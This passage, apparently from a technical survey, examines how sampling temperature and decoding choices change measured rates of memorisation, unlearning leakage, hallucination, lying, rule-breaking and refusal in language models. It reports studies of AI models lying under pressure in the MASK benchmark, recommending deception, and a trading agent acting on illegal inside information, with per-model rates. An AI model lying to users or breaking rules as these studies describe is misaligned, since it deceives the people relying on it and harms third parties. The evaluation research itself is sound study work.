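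Exact matching misses reproduced passages that differ from the original only in a comma or a space. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that OLMo 2 32B exactly reproduced 0.61% of a sample of Wikipedia passages with greedy decoding. Counting passages with at least a 0.1% chance of extraction raised the rate to 1.42%, and allowing up to five token edits raised it to 2.57%. For passages written after the model's training, the rate stayed near zero under all three measures.

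Short passages need a stricter comparison, because a model can often predict ten tokens that it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, showed that OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen ten-token passages from Wikipedia about 24% as often as passages from its training data. They set the threshold for memorisation from similar text that the model has not seen. If N such passages serve as controls, the test calculates:

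$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the passage}}{N + 1}$$

A small value means ordinary predictability is an unlikely explanation. For 50-token passages from books, Llama 3.1 70B's thresholds were between 10^-27 and 10^-21. A passage can therefore show clear signs of memorisation even if a user would need a billion trillion attempts to see it. The paper calls memorised text "extractable" only if a realistic number of attempts is nearly certain to produce it.

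### What comparison would establish forgetting

Exact unlearning should produce a model that behaves like one retrained without the forget set. To test this, evaluators would need to give both models the same questions, decoding settings and grader, then compare leakage across a range of sample counts. They should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as forgetting, because a small test could easily miss a real difference. Testing the original model too shows how much there was to forget.

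Evaluators should also compare individual questions, because averages can hide opposite changes. In NPO's results on TOFU, switching from greedy decoding to sampling raised the average score from 0 to 0.107 on questions that had looked safe and lowered it from 1 to 0.624 on questions that had leaked. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall average moved only from 0.190 to 0.205.

A score far below the control's also departs from exact unlearning. *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) treats a method as successful if its answers resemble those of a model trained only on the retain set, including that model's false answers. RULE does not meet this standard, since it scores 0.041 at k = 128 and the control scores 0.622. A model that avoids the right answer more often than ignorance would explain is still influenced by that answer. If the aim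 is to keep dangerous information from ever appearing, though, a score below the control's is an advantage.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that retraining a large modern model to test unlearning is too expensive. The work on memorised text suggests a control that works without retraining: asking the same kinds of question about comparable facts the model has never seen. For TOFU, these could be facts about newly invented authors. The rate of right answers would estimate how much leakage comes from guessing and grading errors. More leakage on the forget set would be evidence that knowledge remains, but equal leakage would not prove that it is gone, since a different prompt might reveal more.

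Stronger tests search for prompts that bring out the forgotten answers, or train the model further, but both methods can add information about the answers. Feng and colleagues estimate that one 100-token prompt from such a search could hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 bits needed to encode the correct answers it produced. Repeated sampling adds no such information, so its results are easier to interpret, provided the evaluator subtracts what a model without the knowledge would get right.

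## How often a model hallucinates, and what kind of error it makes

A hallucination is a false statement presented as fact, whatever its cause. Some evaluators measure how often a model hallucinates at given settings. Others start from one wrong answer, sample more answers to the same question, and use them to diagnose whether the model lacks the fact, made a slip, or has settled on something false. Changing the temperature within the usual range has little effect on the hallucination rate but can completely change the diagnosis.

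### Hallucination rates and temperature

Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on all 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A judge model rated 61.1% of answers both true and informative under greedy decoding, and 62.1% at T = 0.3. The difference is well within noise (95% confidence interval −1.6 to +3.5 points). A small real effect is still possible, because the test could reliably detect only differences of about 4.8 points or more.

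Going from greedy decoding to T = 0.3 changed the verdict on 14% of the questions but moved the score by only one point. The verdict improved on 61 questions and worsened on 53, so the changes mostly cancelled out.

Sun also tested decoding methods meant to make answers more truthful. DoLa contrasts the scores from late and early layers of the network, contrastive decoding subtracts the scores of a weaker model, and a learned adapter corrects the scores with a small trained network. Earlier papers had reported gains of 10 to 30 points on TruthfulQA, mostly for models with little or no instruction tuning. In Sun's test on 100 questions, none of these methods beat simply setting T = 0.3. The learned adapter had seemed to gain 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with the test. When trained on other data, it scored 2.0 points below greedy decoding on the full benchmark, a difference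 that could be noise.

The judge model and its instructions affected scores far more than the temperature did. Greedy decoding scored 59%, 70% or 83% depending on the judge model and instructions used. Results also depend on whether a good answer must be informative as well as true, since a model can hallucinate less by saying less. Strengthening contrastive decoding raised the share of true answers from 84% to 93%, but the share of informative ones fell from 76% to 42%.

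Other benchmarks also show small effects of temperature. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked models about 1,094 obscure facts on which published sources disagree, and counted how often a model gave both accounts and nothing false. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed this rate by at most 0.46 points. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) found that temperature had a negligible effect in long conversations about law, medicine, research and code.

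Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, concludes that setting the temperature to zero can increase hallucination for most models. Roig gave 35 open models a set of invented documents and asked about people and things that appear in none of them, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Roig tested 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, each at T = 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. In 53% of the combinations, one of the temperatures above zero gave the lowest fabrication rate.

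Of the four temperature settings, T = 0 came out best in 47% of combinations. If temperature made no difference, it would have come out best in about 25%, and one of the three higher settings in about 75%. The results therefore don't show that raising the temperature above zero reduces fabrication. Temperature also had a small effect compared with the choice of model. On the shortest documents, the models' lowest fabrication rates ranged from 1% to 78%. One model fabricated 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on another of the same type, both at T = 0.

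Hallucination increases at high enough temperatures. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *HalluDial*, measured how often models' dialogue replies contradicted known facts or the source material provided. The rate stayed fairly flat at low temperatures, then rose steeply as the temperature increased further.

The softmax formula can produce exactly this shape. Suppose the right token has a probability of 0.98, and 10,000 absurd tokens share the remaining 0.02 equally. The chance of drawing an absurd token is:

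| Temperature | Chance of an absurd token |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.007% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 1.3 | 30% |
| 1.5 | 62% |

Top-p 0.95 would remove all the absurd tokens at T = 1, because the right token's probability alone exceeds 95%. It would not help much at T = 1.3, where the right token has a probability of only 70% and the rule has to keep most of the absurd tokens to reach 95%.

Sun's comparison of T = 0 and T = 0.3 falls in the flat part of the curve, so it doesn't conflict with the older finding. A claim that temperature doesn't affect hallucination needs to specify a temperature range.

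### Reasoning effort and the AA-Omniscience figures

Published hallucination rates often mix levels of reasoning effort. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures hallucination with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, also at maximum effort, but 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

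These percentages do not mean that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers were false. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

If the hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus declined questions, a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other ten wrongly has a rate of 100%. A model that gets 20 right, gets 20 wrong and declines 60 has a rate of 25%, even though it gives twice as many false answers.

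With this formula, more reasoning can raise the rate even if it reduces the number of wrong answers. Suppose that without reasoning a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong, and declines 30. Its rate is 30/60, or 50%. If with reasoning it gets 60 right and 24 wrong, and declines 16, it gives fewer wrong answers, but its rate rises to 24/40, or 60%.

Separating the effect of reasoning effort from that of the model requires testing the same model at several effort levels. HalluWorld did this with GPT-5.5 and found almost no difference between levels. In HalluHard, Fan and colleagues found that turning reasoning on reduced hallucination in conversations, but that more effort did not necessarily reduce it further. If that pattern holds for newer models, the difference between maximum and high effort would explain little of the gap between 59% and 11%. But neither study used AA-Omniscience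 or these models, and both used different formulas for the hallucination rate. HalluHard's rate, for example, is the share of checkable claims that are unsupported.

### Missing knowledge and errors despite knowledge

A wrong answer can mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact and answered wrongly anyway. The remedy differs, since a model that lacks a fact needs an outside source, while a better prompt might be enough for one that has it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated the two in three steps:

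1. They asked each question after three solved examples, and took one greedy answer and five answers sampled at T = 0.5.
2. If all six answers were right, they counted the fact as known. If none was right, they counted the error as one of missing knowledge. They left out everything in between.
3. They asked the known questions again with a different prompt, using greedy decoding. A wrong answer now counted as an error despite knowledge.

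The greedy answer is included because a handful of samples can miss the most likely answer. The samples can show when the greedy answer is right by only a narrow margin.

The new prompts ranged from a plain request for accurate answers to a set of worked examples with wrong solutions. With these prompts, three small open models got 4% to 24% of the known questions wrong. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B had correctly given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked for factual answers. These errors overlap with recall failures, but here the evidence that the model has the fact is its correct answer when the same question is asked another way.

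Adding a further instruction to be factual corrected 9% to 51% of the errors the model made despite knowing the answer, depending on the model and prompt, but less than 4% of the other errors. Part of this difference comes from how Simhi and colleagues chose the questions. For the errors despite knowledge, they used only questions the model could answer correctly six times out of six, so almost any change of prompt had a good chance of restoring the right answer.

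They also checked whether their settings mattered by varying the temperature between 0.5 and 1.5, drawing five or ten samples, and changing the examples and the answer length. Pairs of settings agreed on 92% to 94% of questions on average, which is reassuring for statistics about a whole benchmark.

It is less reassuring for individual facts. Only about 5% of questions fell between known and unknown, while SliCK, which samples far more answers, put 17% of facts in its WeaklyKnown category alone. The models and questions were different, but five samples are bound to miss some weak knowledge. If a model gives the right answer in 10% of samples, five samples will miss it 59% of the time, and if the greedy answer is also wrong, the test will classify the fact as unknown.

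### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and evaluators often use it to predict which answers are hallucinations. The idea is that a model without a stored answer will probably generate a different one each time.

Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, follow a common recipe. They take a main answer at T = 0.1, then sample several more at T = 1 and group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. The entropy is:

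$$H = -\sum_c p(c) \log_2 p(c)$$

Here p(c) is the probability of the group of answers with meaning c, which an evaluator can estimate by its share of the samples.

Suppose ten samples about Australia's capital are "Sydney" four times, "Sydney, New South Wales" once, Canberra three times and Melbourne twice. The two wordings of Sydney form one group, so the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2:

$$H = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1.74 + 0.2 \times 2.32 = 1.49 \text{ bits}$$

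If the evaluator treated the two wordings as different answers, the entropy would be 1.85 bits, and the model would look more uncertain than it is. If all ten samples were Canberra, the entropy would be zero.

Semantic entropy would also be zero if all ten answers were Sydney, because it detects disagreement between samples and cannot flag an error that appears in every one. Ji and colleagues point out that a model that declines to answer every time also gets a low score. In their data, the model declined some questions at T = 0.1 but answered them in at least one sample at T = 1, so whether a model "admits that it doesn't know" can also depend on decoding.

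Sampling temperature directly affects the entropy. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) varied the temperature from 0.3 to 1.2. Higher temperatures generally left fewer questions where all the answers had the same meaning, but they did not consistently make hallucinations easier to detect. Raising the temperature can reveal that a model has several candidate answers, but it can also add variation unrelated to whether the answer is true.

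*Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) notes that common inference software, including OpenAI's API, typically reports token probabilities at T = 1, whatever temperature it used to choose the tokens. With such software, changing the temperature doesn't change an uncertainty score computed from those probabilities for a given text. It can still change the score for the model's answer, because the model may generate a different text.

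### Errors that appear in nearly every sample

The size of the blind spot depends on how often models repeat their errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors that models made with high certainty on questions they had otherwise answered correctly. They measured certainty by the probability of the first token, its lead over the second most likely token, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still fell on the "certain" side of the cut-off.

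The same questions tended to produce high-certainty errors again when the researchers changed the prompt, so these errors were not just measurement noise. For Llama on trivia questions, the high-certainty errors under the two prompts overlapped by 27% when certainty was measured by first-token probability, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors. With semantic entropy, the figures were 17% and 3%.

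Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, link confident errors to post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant. They compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions, using greedy decoding. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The base models made such errors on 0.2% to 0.5% of questions, and the tuned versions on 2.5% to 9.3%.

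They then took 1,000 confident errors and drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures:

| Temperature | Same wrong answer, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Right answer, Mistral-7B-Instruct | Same wrong answer, Qwen3-8B | Right answer, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 1.2% | 96.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 3.8% | 86.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 7.1% | 72.3% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 44.1% | 12.4% | 49.5% | 10.8% |

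Raising the temperature mostly replaced one wrong answer with others. For Mistral, the repeated error became 24 points less common between T = 0.7 and T = 1, but the right answer became only 5 points more common. Someone judging the same model by its errors might conclude that it is guessing at T = 1, where its answers vary, but that it has a firm false belief at T = 0.2, where it repeats one answer.

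The exact percentages may be unreliable. Huang and colleagues describe the repetition figure as a share of errors in one place and a share of samples in another, and it is lower than their own definition implies. If an answer has three tokens with an average probability of 0.95, sampling at T = 1 should reproduce it at least 86% of the time. A repetition rate of 44% would require answers of about 16 tokens or more, but the prompt asked for only a name. The new samples may have differed from the original test in some other way. If so, short confident errors could persist more often than the table suggests.

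As with benchmark scores, the averages do not show how many of these errors more sampling could correct. Ten samples at T = 1 could include a right answer for between 12.4% and 73% of Mistral's questions, depending on how the right answers are spread across the questions.

The papers disagree about how useful semantic entropy is. A standard measure of a detector is the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one, where 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. Huang and colleagues report 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones, which would make the method useless on the models people use. But Ji and colleagues got 0.79 for an instruction-tuned Llama model on trivia questions. For a Qwen model on questions about obscure subjects, they got only 0.53, while the doubt expressed in the wording of the answers scored 0.76. Semantic entropy clearly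 has a weakness on instruction-tuned models, but its size varies so much between models and question sets that a figure from one case cannot be applied to another.

### Classifying errors by what corrects them

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose to classify errors by whether asking differently brings out the right answer. After a wrong answer, the evaluator tries rephrased questions, other instructions and other decoding settings, none of which may contain hints. The result determines the class:

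- If any attempt gives the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". The name comes from a trick question about how many animals Moses took on the ark, which people answer although they know it was Noah.
- If no attempt is right and at least one expresses uncertainty, the class is "expressed uncertainty", which the paper does not count as hallucination.
- If every attempt is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, the error is a "confabulation".

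Whether an error is a semantic illusion or a confabulation predicts fairly well whether it can be fixed. Seven methods that rely on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 4% of the confabulations.

Like pass@k, the rule for a semantic illusion requires only one right answer among several attempts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that further attempts can only move an error from confabulation to semantic illusion. They therefore treat the number of confabulations as an upper limit on how much the model cannot access. But the rule also counts a lucky guess as access. The typical question classed as a semantic illusion got a right answer in only 13% to 17% of rephrasings. If each rephrasing independently has a 13% chance of getting a right answer, ten rephrasings will all fail about a quarter of the time, and the evaluator will report a confabulation.

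The tests used greedy decoding and four sampling settings, with T = 0.2 or 0.7 and top-p 0.80 or 0.95. In one check at T = 0.7 and top-p 0.95, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same answer word for word only 34% of the time, but the labels matched 85% of the time. Within this range, decoding seems to change an answer's wording more than its label.

A change in the instructions had a much bigger effect. With three instructions that only asked for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding a fourth instruction that allowed the model to say "I don't know" changed these shares to 4% and 32%. The answers to the original questions were the same in both cases. Many were false statements presented as fact, which are hallucinations under the definition used here even if the model would admit uncertainty when invited to.

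### One error at several temperatures

In the Australian example (Sydney 0.45, Canberra 0.30, Melbourne 0.25), temperature alone can change how evaluators classify the wrong greedy answer, Sydney. Suppose these probabilities are the same for every phrasing, and three evaluators sample answers to classify the error. The first calculates semantic entropy. The second draws five samples and reports missing knowledge if none is correct, as Simhi and colleagues do. The third draws ten samples and, following Kim and colleagues, reports a semantic illusion if any is correct and a confabulation otherwise.

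| Temperature of the samples | Semantic entropy | Chance of "missing knowledge" | Chance of "semantic illusion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.54 bits | 17% | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.40 bits | 23% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.76 bits | 55% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 bits | 92% | 16% |
| 0 | 0 bits | 100% | 0% |

The network's own probabilities are the same at T = 1 and T = 0.1, but the error looks different. At T = 1, it looks like a slip by a model that is unsure between three cities. At T = 0.1, there is an 82% chance that all ten samples are Sydney, which makes the error look like a settled false belief.

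High temperatures can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose another model almost always answers wrongly, giving Sydney a probability of 0.999 and Canberra 0.001. At T = 1, ten samples have a 1% chance of including Canberra. At T = 2, the chance is 27%, and an evaluator who saw Canberra among the samples might well call the error a semantic illusion. Sampling at T = 1 without truncation avoids both problems for short answers, because the frequencies then estimate the model's own probabilities.

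## Whether a model lies, breaks rules or refuses

A model that names Sydney as Australia's capital has made a false statement, but it has lied only if its answers elsewhere indicate that it believes the statement is false. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement S that differs from the model's belief B and that the model intends someone to accept as true. B need not be correct, so a model that believes Sydney is the capital and answers Canberra with that intent is lying, even though its answer is right.

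To judge whether a model lied, an evaluator needs two pieces of text from it, one for what it believes and one for what it states. A decoder produces both, so sampling alone can cause a mismatch between them.

### How an unsure model can look like a liar

Suppose the model in the Australian example has no reason to deceive anyone. It gives Sydney a probability of 0.45, Canberra 0.30 and Melbourne 0.25, both when the evaluator asks for its belief and when it makes its statement. The share of runs that count as lies depends on how the evaluator reads each one:

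| Belief | Statement | Runs scored as lies |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | Greedy answer | 0% |
| Greedy answer | One sample at T = 1 | 55% |
| One sample at T = 1 | One sample at T = 1 | 64.5% |
| Three samples at T = 1, which must all agree | One sample at T = 1 | 8% |

In the second row, the evaluator records Sydney as the model's belief. The sampled statement is Canberra 30% of the time, and the evaluator scores it as lying even though it is the right answer. Melbourne accounts for the other 25 points.

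Requiring three matching answers removes most of these false accusations, because an unsure model gives the same city three times in only 13% of runs. In the other 87%, the evaluator concludes that the model has no belief to contradict. But this check works only with sampling. At T = 0, the model would give the same answer all three times in practically every run, and the evaluator would record Sydney as a firm belief.

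### How MASK measures belief

MASK contains 1,500 examples. Each has a proposition that can be checked, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, and a pressure prompt that gives the model a motive to state something false about it. The evaluator takes S from the model's reply to the pressure prompt. The evaluator finds B by asking about the proposition directly three times without pressure, plus two indirect questions if the proposition is yes-or-no. In one of the six types of example, the prompt contains the facts, so the evaluator doesn't need to ask.

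A judge model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, and a program compares the values. If the belief answers are inconsistent, the model has no belief and cannot count as lying. Evasive replies to the pressure prompt don't count as lies either. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic verdict 86.4% of the time.

The paper specifies low reasoning effort for OpenAI's o3-mini, but it does not state a temperature for any model. Its repeated runs show that the draw matters. Besides the main score from one run of each pressure prompt, it reports how often a model lied at least once in ten runs:

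| Model | Lied in a single run | Lied at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o | 44.5% | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.5% | 46.7% |

Llama lied less than Claude by the first measure but more by the second. As with pass@k, which model looks better can depend on the number of samples.

GPT-4o's lies were also concentrated on certain examples. If it had a 44.5% chance of lying on every example, it would lie at least once in ten runs on 99.7% of them. The measured figure was 63.0%. GPT-4o had no consistent belief on some of the remaining examples, but on many it was probably just very unlikely to lie. Still, the gap between 44.5% and 63.0% means that on at least 18% of examples GPT-4o lied in some runs and not in others.

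### Lying as a probability

Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, use a definition that doesn't compare two answers:

$$P(\text{lying}) = 1 - P(\text{truth} \mid \text{lying intent})$$

P(truth | lying intent) is the total probability of all correct answers, averaged over a set of questions, when the prompt tells the model to lie or gives it a reason to. For example, one prompt tells a Llama model to lie about the capital of Australia. P(hallucination) is one minus the same quantity when the prompt is an ordinary one.

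In one experiment, Huan and colleagues accounted for what the model believed by selecting the questions. They kept only those on which the model hallucinated with a probability below 0.1 when asked normally, but lied with a probability above 0.9 when told to. Without this selection, a model that didn't know Canberra is the capital of Australia would be counted as lying when it named another city.

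An evaluator who can read the model's probabilities can compute P(lying) from the formula without sampling. Huan and colleagues also estimate P(lying) from one sampled answer per question, which gives the same result on average only with plain sampling at T = 1. If the right answer to every question had a probability of 0.30 under the lying prompt and some wrong answer had a higher probability, P(lying) would be 70%, but the estimate from greedy decoding would be 100%.

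The formula also counts gibberish as lying, because gibberish isn't the truth, so a high enough temperature would raise any model's score. Huan and colleagues had this problem with gibberish from models whose internals they had altered. For some of those tests, they switched to a graded score that gives 9 points to a convincing lie and 3 to gibberish.

### False answers that the model ranked lower

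A sampled lie may not be the model's most probable answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) calls it "selection misattribution" when an evaluator overlooks this. In one experiment, Shkolnikov gave models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it listed more than five warnings. Shkolnikov recorded the probabilities of both answers before sampling one.

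Truncation made the false answer impossible in all but 123 of 480 cases for Google's Gemma 4 26B, and in all but 31 for Qwen 3.6 27B. In the remaining cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, and false answers appeared even where the model had given the true answer a higher probability. A different truncation rule would have produced a different number of apparent lies from the same probabilities.

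Comparing the probabilities directly avoids this problem and also allows a test for intent. Shkolnikov described an automated trader that had received inside information, and varied whether its manager already knew. When the manager didn't know, Gemma's preference for denying the tip was 59 percentage points higher on positively worded questions, but only 8 points higher on negatively worded ones. The comparison involves no sampling, so decoding cannot explain the difference. The method requires access to the model's probabilities.

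Shkolnikov also doubts that a later question can reveal an earlier belief. In a guessing game, the models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain its own secret choice. When asked afterwards which option they had chosen, the models spread their answers over all ten. When the prompt named a secret choice, they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. An evaluator who sampled answers from the version with no named choice could easily mistake the variation for a model changing its story.

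### Stable scores and unstable recommendations

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception when nothing in the prompt encourages it. They gave models a list of who can contact whom and asked whether one person could reach another through the chain. In some lists one link was missing, so the right answer was no. They then asked about a shorter stretch of the chain with the same gap. They treat the answer to the long question as the model's statement and the answer to the short one as its belief. Their "deceptive behaviour score" is the chance that the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right. A second score, for "deceptive intention", measures whether the model errs more often by completing broken chains or by breaking complete ones.

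For OpenAI models and chains of ten people, both scores stayed largely the same from T = 0 to T = 1. This is the best evidence here that a deception measure can be insensitive to temperature, but it covers one developer and one level of difficulty. Both scores are also averages over many questions, so individual results could have changed without moving them much. In Sun's test on TruthfulQA, a small change in temperature altered 14% of verdicts but moved the average by one point.

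It is also doubtful that the scores measure lying. Long chains are harder than short ones, so ordinary mistakes produce a positive behaviour score. A model that answered both questions by tossing a coin would score 0.25, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.27 on chains of ten, though its results for normal and reversed wordings differed more than coin tosses would. Wu and colleagues accept that neither score is enough alone and rely on both being high together. Shkolnikov objects that lopsided errors can still come from limited ability, and that misleading the user brings the model no evident benefit. The pattern that stayed stable across temperatures may just be reasoning errors.

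Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that individual answers were much less stable. The models had to recommend either honesty or deception in dilemmas where honesty has a downside, such as correcting a manager who praises you for a colleague's work. This tests whether a model advises deception, not whether it lies. The researchers sampled five reasoning traces per dilemma at T = 1 and compared the first recommendation with the other four. Resampling often changed a deceptive recommendation to an honest one but rarely did the reverse. The pattern held across models and datasets.

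They suggest that deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions of the model's internal space. The resampling result doesn't need that explanation. For two draws from the same dilemma, "deceptive then honest" is exactly as likely as "honest then deceptive", so:

$$\frac{P(\text{flip} \mid \text{first answer deceptive})}{P(\text{flip} \mid \text{first answer honest})} = \frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{deceptive})}$$

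If 80% of recommendations are honest, deceptive ones will flip four times as often as honest ones, regardless of the model's internals. The honest option was the more probable one about 80% of the time before any reasoning, and reasoning raised its probability further.

A test without resampling gives better support. Yuan and colleagues moved step by step between the hidden states of two traces that had led to the same answer. In Gemma 3 12B, the answer's probability stayed above one half along all 192 paths between honest traces, but along only 161 of 192 paths between deceptive traces.

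Under either explanation, a single deceptive recommendation from a mostly honest model is weak evidence of what it would usually recommend on that dilemma.

### Insider trading at eleven temperatures

Temperature had a far larger effect in the Aithos Foundation's test of rule-breaking. The foundation is a research organisation in Amsterdam. In the test, the model acts as a trading agent for a company under financial pressure, receives a confidential tip about a merger, and can trade on it illegally. *Low Temperature Evaluations* (Henselmans and Prinzhorn, November 2025) reports results for six models. Between T = 0 and T = 0.7, violations rose about tenfold for DeepSeek and Qwen, fell for Mistral, and stayed near zero for the Claude and GPT models.

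Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, later gave exact rates, with a seventh model added. They ran each model 300 times at every temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, without truncation:

| Model | Violations at T = 0 | Violations at higher temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 5.3% | Up to 53.3% at T = 0.6, then lower |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.7% | About 30% from T = 0.7 |
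| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | High | Falling slightly, within an overall range of 59% to 76% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B | About 0% | About 0% |

With 300 runs, sampling error on DeepSeek's peak is about 6 points either way, so the 48-point rise is too large to be noise. Someone who tested DeepSeek only at T = 0 would have reported that it rarely trades on inside information, while users at T = 0.6 would have seen it do so about half the time.

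Wording mattered even more than temperature. At a fixed T = 0.7, the violation rate of Llama 3.3 70B ranged from 0% to 88.7% depending on how the scenario was worded, although the model faced the same decision each time. Each rate in the table is therefore specific to one version of one scenario and one temperature.

### Why some rates move and others do not

The softmax formula explains most of this pattern. Suppose the decision comes down to a single choice between breaking the rule, with probability p at T = 1, and keeping it. At temperature T the probability of breaking it becomes:

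$$p_T = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

| Rate at T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.3 | T = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 40% | 36% | 21% | 0% |
| 60% | 64% | 79% | 100% |
| 99% | 99.9% | Almost 100% | 100% |

A behaviour with a probability near 0 or 1 hardly changes, because one option is far more likely at every temperature in this range. Claude and the GPT models behave like the first row. The middle rows are close to 50%, where greedy decoding switches from never producing the behaviour to always producing it. Rates rise with temperature for DeepSeek and Qwen, as in the 40% row, and fall for Mistral, as in the 60% row.

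Two models with rates of 49% and 51% would be almost indistinguishable in use at T = 1. Greedy decoding would report 0% for one and 100% for the other. (At exactly 50%, the rate stays the same at every temperature above zero.)

The formula is only a rough guide because real agents write a lot of text before they act, and temperature affects every token of it. If DeepSeek's behaviour had depended on a single choice, its rate would have kept rising towards 50% with temperature instead of peaking at T = 0.6.

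### Refusals

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, a study first released in December 2025 and since revised, applied the same kind of test to refusals. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests from two standard benchmarks to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the share of requests on which the label differed between the five seeds at the same temperature:

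| Temperature | Average | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8% | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 13.9% | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 16.8% | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 19.4% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Many of these flips involve partial compliance. Across all 20 replies, the label changed at least once for 24.9% of requests on average. Counting partial compliance as refusal lowered this to 11.4%, and counting it as compliance lowered it to 17.8%.

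The flips were concentrated in requests where it is unclear whether the model should refuse. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label. None of the 15 self-harm requests were unstable. This fits the arithmetic above, since replies can't vary much when a model refuses almost every time.

For Llama, Larsen also checked how often a single reply matched the majority label. The match rate was 92.5% pooled over all temperatures, 98.7% for greedy decoding and 90.3% at T = 1. The greedy figure compares greedy replies only with each other, so it is evidence that the test is repeatable, but not that it predicts behaviour at T = 1. A majority label can also hide a minority of replies that comply.

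Some of the flips at T = 0 came from the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Larsen had left it at its default temperature of 1, so its labels could vary even when the replies were identical. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical greedy replies to 154 requests, and the judge labelled the replies to nine of those requests inconsistently. Other flips came from real differences between greedy replies. Llama's five replies were identical for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5's for only 17.6%.

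### When nothing happens in n tries

A test that finds no lies or violations doesn't show that the rate is zero. The bound that Scholten and colleagues used for leaks after unlearning applies here too. It sets the chance of seeing no event in n independent samples to 5% and solves for the rate p:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. The shortcut works well above about 30 samples, and smaller tests need the exact formula:

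| Samples without an event | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that refuses five times out of five at one temperature could still fail to refuse 45% of the time. Finding no violations in 300 runs of the insider-trading test is consistent with a violation rate of 1%, which would mean 10,000 violations in a million such decisions.

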